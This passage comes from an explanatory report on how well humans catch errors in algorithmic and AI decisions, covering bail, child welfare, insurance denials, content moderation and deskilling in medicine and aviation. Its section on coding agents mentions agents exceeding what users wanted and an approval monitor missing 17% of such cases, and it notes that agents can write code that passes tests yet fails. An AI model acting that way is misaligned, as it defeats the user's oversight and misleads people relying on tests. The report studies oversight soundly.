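Hotline staff also reduced a racial disparity in the tool's recommendations. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions in the same county. Following the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 points. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, recruiters and bankers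 followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. The smaller gap in the county shows that overrides can change who bears the burden of a system's errors, though it does not prove that the individual decisions were more accurate.

### Bail judges and the missing outcomes

When there is no known fault to study, researchers can compare overrides with what happened later, but the override often determines whether anyone can observe the outcome. If an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge detains him, nobody will learn whether he would have missed his court date or committed a crime. Similarly, in VioGén, if an officer raises a woman's risk rating and the extra protection prevents an attack, the record looks the same as it would for a false alarm.

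*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2023) dealt with this by comparing bail judges. Courts often assign defendants to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. The more lenient judges' cases therefore show what happens after release to people whom stricter judges would have detained.

In an invented example, two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 950, of whom 190 fail by missing court or being arrested again. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 fail. The lenient judge's 250 extra releases led to 85 more failures, a rate of about 34%, compared with 15% among the people the strict judge released. The strict judge was evidently detaining riskier people than those she released. To find out whether her judgement beats the algorithm's, researchers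 must also estimate how often released people would have failed if the algorithm had chosen the same number to detain.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. These judges appeared to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events.

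The method assumes, among other things, that judges' caseloads are comparable and that results from lenient judges also apply to people whom almost every judge detains. Judges may also have aims other than preventing missed court dates and new crimes, such as sparing a parent from jail. But the finding about the 10% matters for anyone appointing overseers, because the average override rate would not have identified those judges. A court would have to measure each judge's results, and a judge with few overrides would provide too little data.

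Employers have a similar problem, because they never see how a rejected applicant would have performed. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often overrode the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner, even when their applicant pools were similar. A manager might override for good reasons that length of service doesn't capture, but these firms would probably have gained by allowing fewer overrides.

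Researchers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by using old cases in which everyone was released. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, had people predict whether former inmates would return to prison, with help from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. The algorithm's help made the predictions more accurate. Singh and Castillo cite this work as evidence that both laypeople and experts tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending. That tendency is a reason to record whether each override raises or lowers the rating, because staff who mostly raise ratings may be adding to an error they already share.

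### Claims reviewed in seconds

Sometimes a log shows that an overseer had too little time to check the output, whatever her ability. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organisation ProPublica reported that software at the American health insurer Cigna flagged claims in which the treatment did not match a list of approved diagnoses, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

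At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can open a patient's file that quickly, so if the figure is right, the doctors must have caught almost none of the errors that only the file would reveal. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the software sorts claims by matching codes and does not use AI, that it speeds up payment, and that the reviews take place after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. None of this explains how a doctor could have checked the individual claims.

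In a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients' families allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to end payment for nursing care too early, overriding the judgement of the patients' own doctors. They say the algorithm has a 90% error rate, because patients win about nine in ten appeals. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims and let others, including breach of contract, go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations are true.

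The 90% covers only denials that patients appealed, so it is not an error rate in the sense used here. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If so, successful appeals have exposed errors in about 0.18% of all denials, and the 99.8% that were not appealed are unexamined. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials may be much lower than 90%, though it could still be high.

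The Office of Inspector General of the US health department has produced a better estimate for the wider industry. It had experts review a random sample of denials from one week in June 2019 at 15 large insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of Medicare. The office reported in 2022 that 13% of the refusals to authorise care in advance were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample included denials made with and without software, so the 13% measures the whole process and cannot be attributed to an algorithm. But the review shows that a regulator can measure wrong denials without waiting for patients to appeal.

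### How often users approve an AI agent's actions

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than most other systems. Anthropic's Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, by default asks permission before actions that could do damage. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of these requests. They reject 7%, a higher rate than at the Polish job centres, but rejecting an agent's action usually takes one keystroke and no justification.

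Experienced users are more likely to let an AI agent act without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

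Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and it may be a better use of attention. But the experienced users chose to keep using the product, so they may have differed from the others from the start. They may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. The increase in interruptions could reflect better supervision, more errors to notice, or both.

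Approval figures also omit much of what users do to control an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the same technology company as the researchers. The developers restricted agents before starting them, planned the work with them, watched them run and reviewed the results. Someone who has confined an agent to a few harmless files can sensibly approve everything it does there. But some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, though an agent can write code that passes its tests and still doesn't work.

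Anthropic tested the software that can now approve actions in place of the user on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The software missed 17% of them, but with only 52 cases, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 93%. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Users' 93% approval rate does not show how often people catch such actions. Showing users the same 52 actions among ordinary requests would measure this.

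## Human review in content moderation

Content moderation is probably the largest setting in which people check an AI's decisions. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. Moderators can't catch wrong removals they never see, so the share they catch depends first on which decisions the platform sends them.

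### From detection to a second decision

Suppose a woman in Poland posts an insult that a stranger sent her, in order to condemn it. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes what happens next. Software compares the post with copies of banned content, and AI models estimate how likely it is to break a rule. The software can remove the post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or queue it for a moderator. The queue also contains posts that users reported. Software moves the most harmful and fastest-spreading posts to the front. The moderator decides whether the post breaks a rule and records which one. Meta uses these records to train its models.

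If Meta removes the post, its author can appeal and Meta reviews it again. Someone who reported the post can also appeal if Meta leaves it up. Whoever loses may be able to take the dispute to an independent settlement body, a court or the Oversight Board, which Meta set up for difficult cases.

In the first half of 2025, software made 81% of Facebook's 23.8 million post removals in the EU. It made 99% of removals for spam, but only 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement, where context matters more. Moderators who review queued posts usually decide in place of the AI. They oversee the AI mainly on appeal, when they can reverse a removal it has already made.

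Errors are much more common among appeals than in most oversight work, which makes them easier to catch. The number of posts Meta restored was 35% of the number users appealed. If Overseer A weighs both kinds of mistake equally, she should catch about 75% of the errors when 35% of the removals she reviews are wrong, compared with 32% when 5% are. Users in effect find the errors for her, but only the ones they notice and care about.

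### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to decide these appeals "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automation alone, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Verfassungsblog (2024), a blog on constitutional law, argues that this wording lets staff supervise at a high level without examining every complaint. On that reading, software could propose each decision while a qualified manager monitored the totals, which would catch few individual errors.

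Verfassungsblog warns that human review of every complaint could require an enormous amount of labour. Facebook's figures suggest that it could staff a brief review of each one. In six months, it received about 8 million EU complaints about removed posts, closed accounts and posts it had left up. Spending one minute on each would take about 133,000 hours, or roughly 150 people working full time for those six months. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 1,500 people.

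Article 15 of the DSA also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation systems. Under Article 42, platforms with more than 45 million EU users must break these indicators down by language and report how many moderators they have, along with the moderators' language skills, qualifications, training and support. Neither article sets a minimum number of moderators or requires platforms to report error rates for the people who check the automated systems.

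### What platforms report

Since July 2025, official templates have included three measures of automated moderation. Precision is the share of removed items that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software removed. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave harmless posts alone.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the first reports that used these templates. The table combines its figures with those from Facebook's own report, Social Media Today's figures for TikTok, and the TikTok reversal figures in Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The periods differ, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

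| | Facebook | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Removals by software, EU | 81% of 23.8 million posts (first half of 2025) | 94.1% of about 104 million uploads (first half of 2026) |
| Precision, EU, second half of 2025 | 96% | 97.6% |
| Recall, EU, second half of 2025 | 52% | 93.8% |
| Reversals | 786,034 posts restored after 2.25 million appeals, EU (first half of 2025) | 8.4 million of 175 million videos reinstated, worldwide (last quarter of 2025) |

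Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%, after rounding, although its software missed about half of the rule-breaking content. Accuracy can be this high because it also counts the harmless posts that the software correctly leaves alone. If 100 of a million posts break the rules, and software removes 52 of them plus two harmless posts, its recall is 52% and its precision 96%, but its accuracy is 99.995%.

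The error rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Meta stated in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram. But according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, Meta's worldwide precision (the share of its removals that were correct) was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, so roughly one removal in ten may have been wrong.

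The platforms probably don't all measure the same thing. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for user content, which would mean its software missed nearly everything it should have caught. Trujillo and colleagues also found that TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, but sent only 169 million records of them to the EU's public database. Facebook reported heavy use of automation but marked none of its database records as fully automated. An outsider can't yet use these figures to rank the platforms.

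### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

In late 2023, TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* gave an error rate of 1.4% for automated moderation, and defined an error as a decision that TikTok had overturned. That definition counts a wrong removal as correct if nobody challenges it. The error rate also falls when TikTok rejects more appeals.

Facebook received about one appeal for every eleven posts it removed. Appeals equaled 4% of removals for spam but 23% for bullying. Spammers may know they broke the rules, whereas someone who quoted an insult to condemn it has good reason to object. People who don't understand the appeal process may not appeal.

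Facebook restored 3.3% as many posts as it removed. If only appealed removals were wrong, the error rate would be about 3.3%. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, it would be about 35%. The true rate is probably between these two figures, but the range cannot be narrowed using the complaint records. Both figures are approximate because some complaints concern earlier removals and, as Meta points out, not every restored post was removed in error.

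Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, propose using reversals as a minimum instead of an estimate. The three authors work at Meta. If ε is the share of successful appeals that did not correct a real mistake, for example because the user supplied new evidence, then

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × successful appeals.

In one example, a platform makes a million removals, promises that at most 3% will be wrong, and later reverses 47,000 of them. Even if a third of those reversals didn't correct real mistakes, the rest corrected over 31,000, more than the 30,000 the platform's target allowed. This is true regardless of how few people appeal or who they are.

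Reversals can be compared with a target only if both cover the same group of removals. TikTok reinstated 4.8% of all the videos it removed worldwide, twice the 2.4% error rate implied by its precision figure for automated decisions in the EU. The gap is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove the precision figure wrong, because the two rates cover different groups of removals.

Agarwal and colleagues also identify a gap in the DSA, which does not require platforms to set a target in advance. There may therefore be no target to check the reversals against. Complaints also cannot disprove a platform's accuracy figure if the platform calculated that figure from them.

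Complaints reveal even less about harmful posts that stay up. Facebook removed 190,252 posts after people complained that it had left them up. If every removal was right and these were its only misses, its recall (the share of harmful posts it caught) would be 99%. Meta put its software's recall at 52% for the following half-year.

Human reviewers could not find every violation that AI misses by watching all the videos. The 175 million videos that TikTok removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 were about 0.5% of uploads, which implies about 35 billion uploads. Watching each for 20 seconds would take more than 400,000 full-time staff. About 600 people could spend 20 seconds on each of TikTok's automated EU removals in the first half of 2026. It is therefore feasible for people to check what the AI removed, but they need user reports, better software and random samples to find what it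 missed.

### Reviewers who disagree about the rules

No later evidence can settle whether a joke about migrants was hateful, whereas a radiologist can often learn from a later scan whether she missed a bleed. Agarwal and colleagues therefore define an error as a departure from the platform's own rules. This definition does not address whether the rules are good or whether everyone at the platform misreads them in the same way.

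Outside reviewers often disagree with the platforms. In the first half of 2025, Meta received 491 decisions about Facebook from independent settlement bodies, and 295 of them (60%) reversed Meta's original decision. Meta reported implementing the bodies' decisions in 32% of disputes. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, reviewed platforms' decisions to leave up reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them, according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. The share was 83% for TikTok and 58% for YouTube. As with the insurance appeals, these percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary decisions are wrong.

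A platform can also reduce wrongful removals by removing less. Meta reported that its weekly enforcement mistakes fell by more than 90% after it relaxed its policies in January 2025. An analysis by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar, cited in *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% that year. In signal detection terms, a higher threshold for removal would explain much of the improvement, but would also let more harmful posts through.

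### Moderators who see a model's answer

Few experiments on AI advice have used professional moderators, and the best-known one measured speed. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese et al., 2024) found that explanations which marked the relevant parts of a post cut moderators' decision time by 7.4%. Generic explanations made no difference, and moderators often ignored them. Faster decisions help clear the queue, but they do not show whether moderators reject a model's wrong labels.

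Experiments on similar tasks suggest that AI explanations can lead reviewers to accept the AI's mistakes. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 80 online workers each checked 20 factual claims. Those who saw a language model's explanations were more accurate overall than unaided workers, but less accurate when the explanation was wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed the AI more when it gave explanations, and much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong.

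A better model doesn't necessarily help either. Participants in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021) agreed with a weaker model's top suggestion in 45% of tasks and a stronger model's in 64%, but they were no more accurate with the stronger model. None of these experiments gives the share of wrong labels that a professional moderator accepts. A platform could measure that share by planting wrong labels for its moderators to review.

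### Time, language and distress

Moderators often have very little time. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) described contractors in Phoenix who spent less than 30 seconds on each Facebook post and judged up to 400 a day. Their target was 95% accuracy, measured by whether auditors agreed with them. Such a target rewards moderators for predicting the auditor's answer, which helps only if the auditor is right. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that reviewers wrongly decided more than one case in ten.

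The woman who quoted an insult in Polish also needs a reviewer who reads Polish. For Facebook and Instagram together, Meta listed 135 reviewers for Polish and 635 for German, but three each for Estonian and Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. About 4,600 others worldwide review content, such as nudity, that they can judge without knowing a particular language. TikTok had no dedicated moderators for Maltese or Irish in early 2024 (Kroet, 2024).

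The number of reviewers doesn't predict how often Meta reverses automated removals. Meta had 343 Italian reviewers, and it later restored 23.1% of the Italian posts that its software had acted on, close to the 24.7% it restored in Maltese. It restored 6.3% of the Irish ones. The low Irish rate could mean that the software works well in Irish, that few people appeal, or that nobody at Meta can recognise a mistake.

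Content moderation can also harm the people who do it. In a survey by Ruth Spence and colleagues (2024), more than a quarter of moderators had moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw disturbing material more often were more distressed. This link was weaker among moderators with supportive colleagues. Distressed moderators probably make more mistakes or look away sooner, but the survey did not measure errors. Letting AI handle the most disturbing posts would protect moderators even if it did not improve detection.

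### Replacing moderators with AI

TikTok's reported number of moderators for the EU fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in August 2026, though the August figure was 64 higher than the previous total it reported. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reported that TikTok and Meta layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers.

According to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), Meta said that AI already did half of its content review in June 2026. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) describes the 90% as a share of the review workload for certain formats, not of staff.

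In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that moderation was now handled by "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people (Heer, 2026). They said the AI often missed nuance, especially outside English, and that users found it harder to get wrong removals reversed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

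Both accounts could be accurate. If human reviewers are wrong in 10% of cases, 13% fewer mistakes would mean an error rate of 8.7%, and an average improvement can hide a decline in smaller languages. Meta's comparison of AI with people also does not show how many of the AI's errors people would have caught. Software can also make the same mistake everywhere at once, which thousands of separate moderators would be unlikely to do by chance. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals.

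As AI takes over the first decision, the remaining moderators' skill in handling appeals matters more, but current reports contain little information about it. Meta already audits random samples of decisions by both its algorithms and its reviewers. The DSA could require platforms to publish the audit results for reviewers by language, and to have outsiders recheck a sample of rejected appeals without seeing the first verdict.

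## Loss of skill after working with automation

A hospital appoints a radiologist to oversee its CT tool because she can read scans without it. Bainbridge argued that people who monitor machines lose such skills for lack of practice. If that is right, the radiologist may be competent when the hospital appoints her but not a few years later. Most of the evidence comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies and from airline pilots.

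### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor withdraws a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. From its introduction in late 2021, the tool switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors used it on some days and not on others.

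The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI: 795 in the three months before the centres introduced the tool and 648 in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

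The doctors may also have been busier. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. But these counts cover only diagnostic examinations, so doctors who swapped screening work for diagnostic work may not have been much busier overall.

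A change in the mix of patients is harder to rule out. After the tool was introduced, more of the patients were men, who have more adenomas, but patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The adjustment accounts for sex and age but not for differences that nobody recorded, and the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of patients in each period. People from further down a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

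The detection rate on days with AI fits that explanation. It was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% before the tool arrived, though this difference could be due to chance. Detection would fall on days with and without AI if the later patients had fewer adenomas, but also if the doctors were searching less carefully and the AI made up only half of the loss. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

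The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's fall could be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the examinations and account for about two thirds of the overall fall. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues say this could be regression to the mean, since centres with unusually high rates in autumn would tend to have more ordinary rates in winter. That could explain why some rates fell more than others, but it explains the average fall only if the combined rate at the four centres was unusually high in autumn by chance.

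*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other published objections. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, and the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, which critics consider hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because advanced adenomas are so rare that the confidence interval includes a fall of almost half, and because doctors might start missing small growths long before large ones.

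Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and suggested that the doctors had changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In an interview published by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk called the fall "a genuine change in behavior". If so, a refresher course on recognising adenomas would not help much.

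van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to speak of skill reallocation. Doctors who leave the spotting of growths to a tool can pay more attention to inspecting the whole bowel wall, which is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in a letter printed with theirs, worried that the loss could be larger for sessile serrated lesions, a hard-to-see kind of growth that the study had not counted. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori agreed that this was possible and described their study as hypothesis-generating.

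### A Norwegian trial finds no lasting loss

The closest thing to a replication of the Polish study is a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Mori worked on both. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

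| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, in the same months as the AI |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after removal |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after removal |

In both Norwegian groups, detection after the tool was removed was not clearly different from detection before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a lasting fall in the odds of detection as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, appearing while doctors alternate between working with and without AI and fading once the AI is removed.

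The two results could also differ because of features of the Norwegian study. The researchers did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, where a loss of skill might show first. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss.

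Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, called it "a reassuring signal". Sánchez also calls the Polish result a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or from a design open to confounding. Neither result settles whether AI makes experienced doctors worse.

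### What pilots forget

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. On arrival, without the autopilot or the display that shows which way to steer, they strayed from the assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases and from the assigned altitude in 5. With everything automated, they strayed from the speed in 4 cases and from the altitude in 1, and the difference could be due to chance.

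The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, four failed to set the final approach course, three descended below the minimum altitude and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. All but one of the 16 made at least one significant error.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the alerts that normally announce a faulty instrument, then introduced three faults. A fault without an alert is similar to an abnormal scan on which an AI tool marks nothing.

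| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Skewed heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| False airspeed readings | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was or act in time. Counting only whether they noticed would have given a catch rate close to 100%. Similarly, an overseer who says a scan looks odd but signs the report unchanged has not caught the error.

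Casner and colleagues could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost, because they had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group that flew without automation. Disuse is still a likely explanation, since all 16 had trained thoroughly in radio navigation and none still practised it. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues describe, did have a baseline, because it trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. They could still control the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and other thinking skills had deteriorated significantly.

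Lack of practice can also make pilots worse at flying by hand. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, deviated further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. Pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul work, so other differences between the groups may have contributed, but the result is a reason not to choose overseers purely by years in the profession.

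If skill at reading scans fades the way the pilots' thinking skills did, overseers are at more risk than the hand-flying results suggest, because most of them do mental rather than manual work. They interpret information, remember what should come next and work out why two sources disagree.

### Skills that people never acquire

The Polish doctors and the airline pilots learned their work before they depended on automation, but a trainee who has AI from the start may never acquire the skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, considers losing a skill an easier problem than never acquiring it, because the loss is visible and teachers can restore the missing practice. But the loss is visible only if someone tests people without AI, and a trainee who never had the skill has no earlier score for comparison.

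Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment on learning with AI. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining faults in code), which is the skill people need to check code written by AI. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks, and having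 to fix them probably taught them how to debug.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the programmers into six patterns of use. The 12 who let the AI write or repair their code without trying to understand it averaged about 33%. Another 12, who asked for explanations or only asked conceptual questions, averaged about 69%, as high as the group without AI. But people chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with.

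The programmers took the quiz straight after the two tasks, and nobody checked whether the gap lasted or affected how well they reviewed AI-written code. Other studies give mixed results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better in mathematics practice but worse in a later test without it. The harm largely disappeared when the AI was designed to guide students instead of giving them answers. The same review cites another experiment that found no later loss of skill.

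In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their results with AI overstated how well they would do without it. An employer who judges a trainee by her work with AI could therefore overestimate how well she would work alone.

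*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) examines practice records from competitive programmers. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement, except among programmers linked to elite competition teams. This fits the idea that some people use AI to replace practice and others to add to it. However, Yao inferred AI use from patterns such as fewer failed attempts and could not observe it directly.

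Training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with an AI tool scored better on quality measures when they later worked independently. The study had only six doctors, so a single talented trainee could have changed the result.

### Learning the AI's mistakes

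People can also learn mistakes from an AI. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, some students kept making the AI's mistake after the researchers switched the AI off. Likewise, if a CT tool never marks a thin layer of blood, a trainee radiologist might learn to see it as normal. Researchers have studied this harm less than the others, but it could be the worst for oversight because the overseer would miss the same cases as the AI.

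Suppose a set of scans contains 100 bleeds and the CT tool marks 90 of them. Radiologist C has lost some skill and now finds 80% of every kind of bleed. Radiologist D is excellent at finding the bleeds that the tool marks but has come to miss the kinds that it misses.

| | Finds, of the 90 bleeds the tool marks | Finds, of the 10 it misses | Detection without the tool | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
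| Radiologist C | 72 | 8 | 80% | 80% |
| Radiologist D | 88 | 2 | 90% | 20% |

D does better in an ordinary test without AI but is far worse as an overseer. The example assumes that each radiologist working with the tool still finds the unmarked bleeds she would have found alone.

How well people perform without AI therefore does not by itself show how often they will catch its errors. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment judged recordings as accurately as ever by themselves, while an increasingly faulty AI made their final answers less accurate. Unaided skill does roughly limit the catch rate, because a radiologist who would not recognise a bleed by herself has little chance of noticing that the tool has missed it.

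Researchers would have to follow the same people over years of working with AI to find out whether they catch fewer of its failures. The colonoscopy studies come closest, since they report detection with and without AI. But neither study separates the growths the AI marked from those the doctor found herself, so a doctor's detection rate with AI could stay high even if she stopped finding growths the AI missed.

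### Practice, simulators and unaided tests

An employer may have little financial reason to maintain skills that are rarely needed. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the cost of missed errors. With a mediocre automated checker, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With an excellent checker, the organisation stops paying for practice and detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it fails. These figures are illustrative, not observed, but they show how an employer could sensibly let skills fade.

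Retraining people after a failure takes time. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, staff lose 10% of their capability each month, and new training takes effect only from the fourth month. After three months of losses, they retain 0.9³, or about 73%, of their original capability. The organisation must therefore start with about 1.37 times (1/0.73) the capability it needs.

Some regulators require practice for this reason. Gan and Gan describe American rules under which an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before returning to duty, and must pass an operating test every year. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires overseers to be competent but does not set a minimum amount of practice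 or a date for rechecking their competence.

The evidence for requiring a minimum amount of practice is strongest for pilots, among whom recent flying is associated with better manual control. This evidence is observational, and a rule that counts landings may not preserve the skills that pilots forget fastest, since a pilot can land three times without having to diagnose a fault. Encouraging practice without requiring it may achieve little. The US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often pilots did so.

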